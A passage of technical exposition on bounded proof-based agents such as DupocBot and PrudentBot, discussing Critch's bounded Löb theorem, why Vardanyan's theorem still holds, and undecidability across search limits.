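Only the first condition remains, and it has the same form as DupocBot's. By Critch's theorem, the two copies cooperate when k is large. The unlimited PrudentBot uses the stronger theory PA+1 for its second search, but the bounded version can use a longer search in PA instead.

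### Why Vardanyan's theorem still holds

Critch's theorem doesn't conflict with Vardanyan's result about listing all the laws, because each use of the theorem proves one quantified sentence about particular programs, such as "for every k above k2, two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". A program can list every sentence of this kind that PA proves, because it can list PA's theorems. The proof of Critch's theorem also doesn't need the Barcan formula. Step 5 goes from one general proof to a short proof of each instance, which is the converse Barcan formula with proof lengths added.

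Even when each search has a limit, questions about all limits can be undecidable. For any program q, we can write an agent with limit k that cooperates unless q halts within k steps. We can find out what the agent does at a particular k by running it. But it cooperates at every limit exactly when q never halts, so no program can list all the agents that cooperate at every limit.
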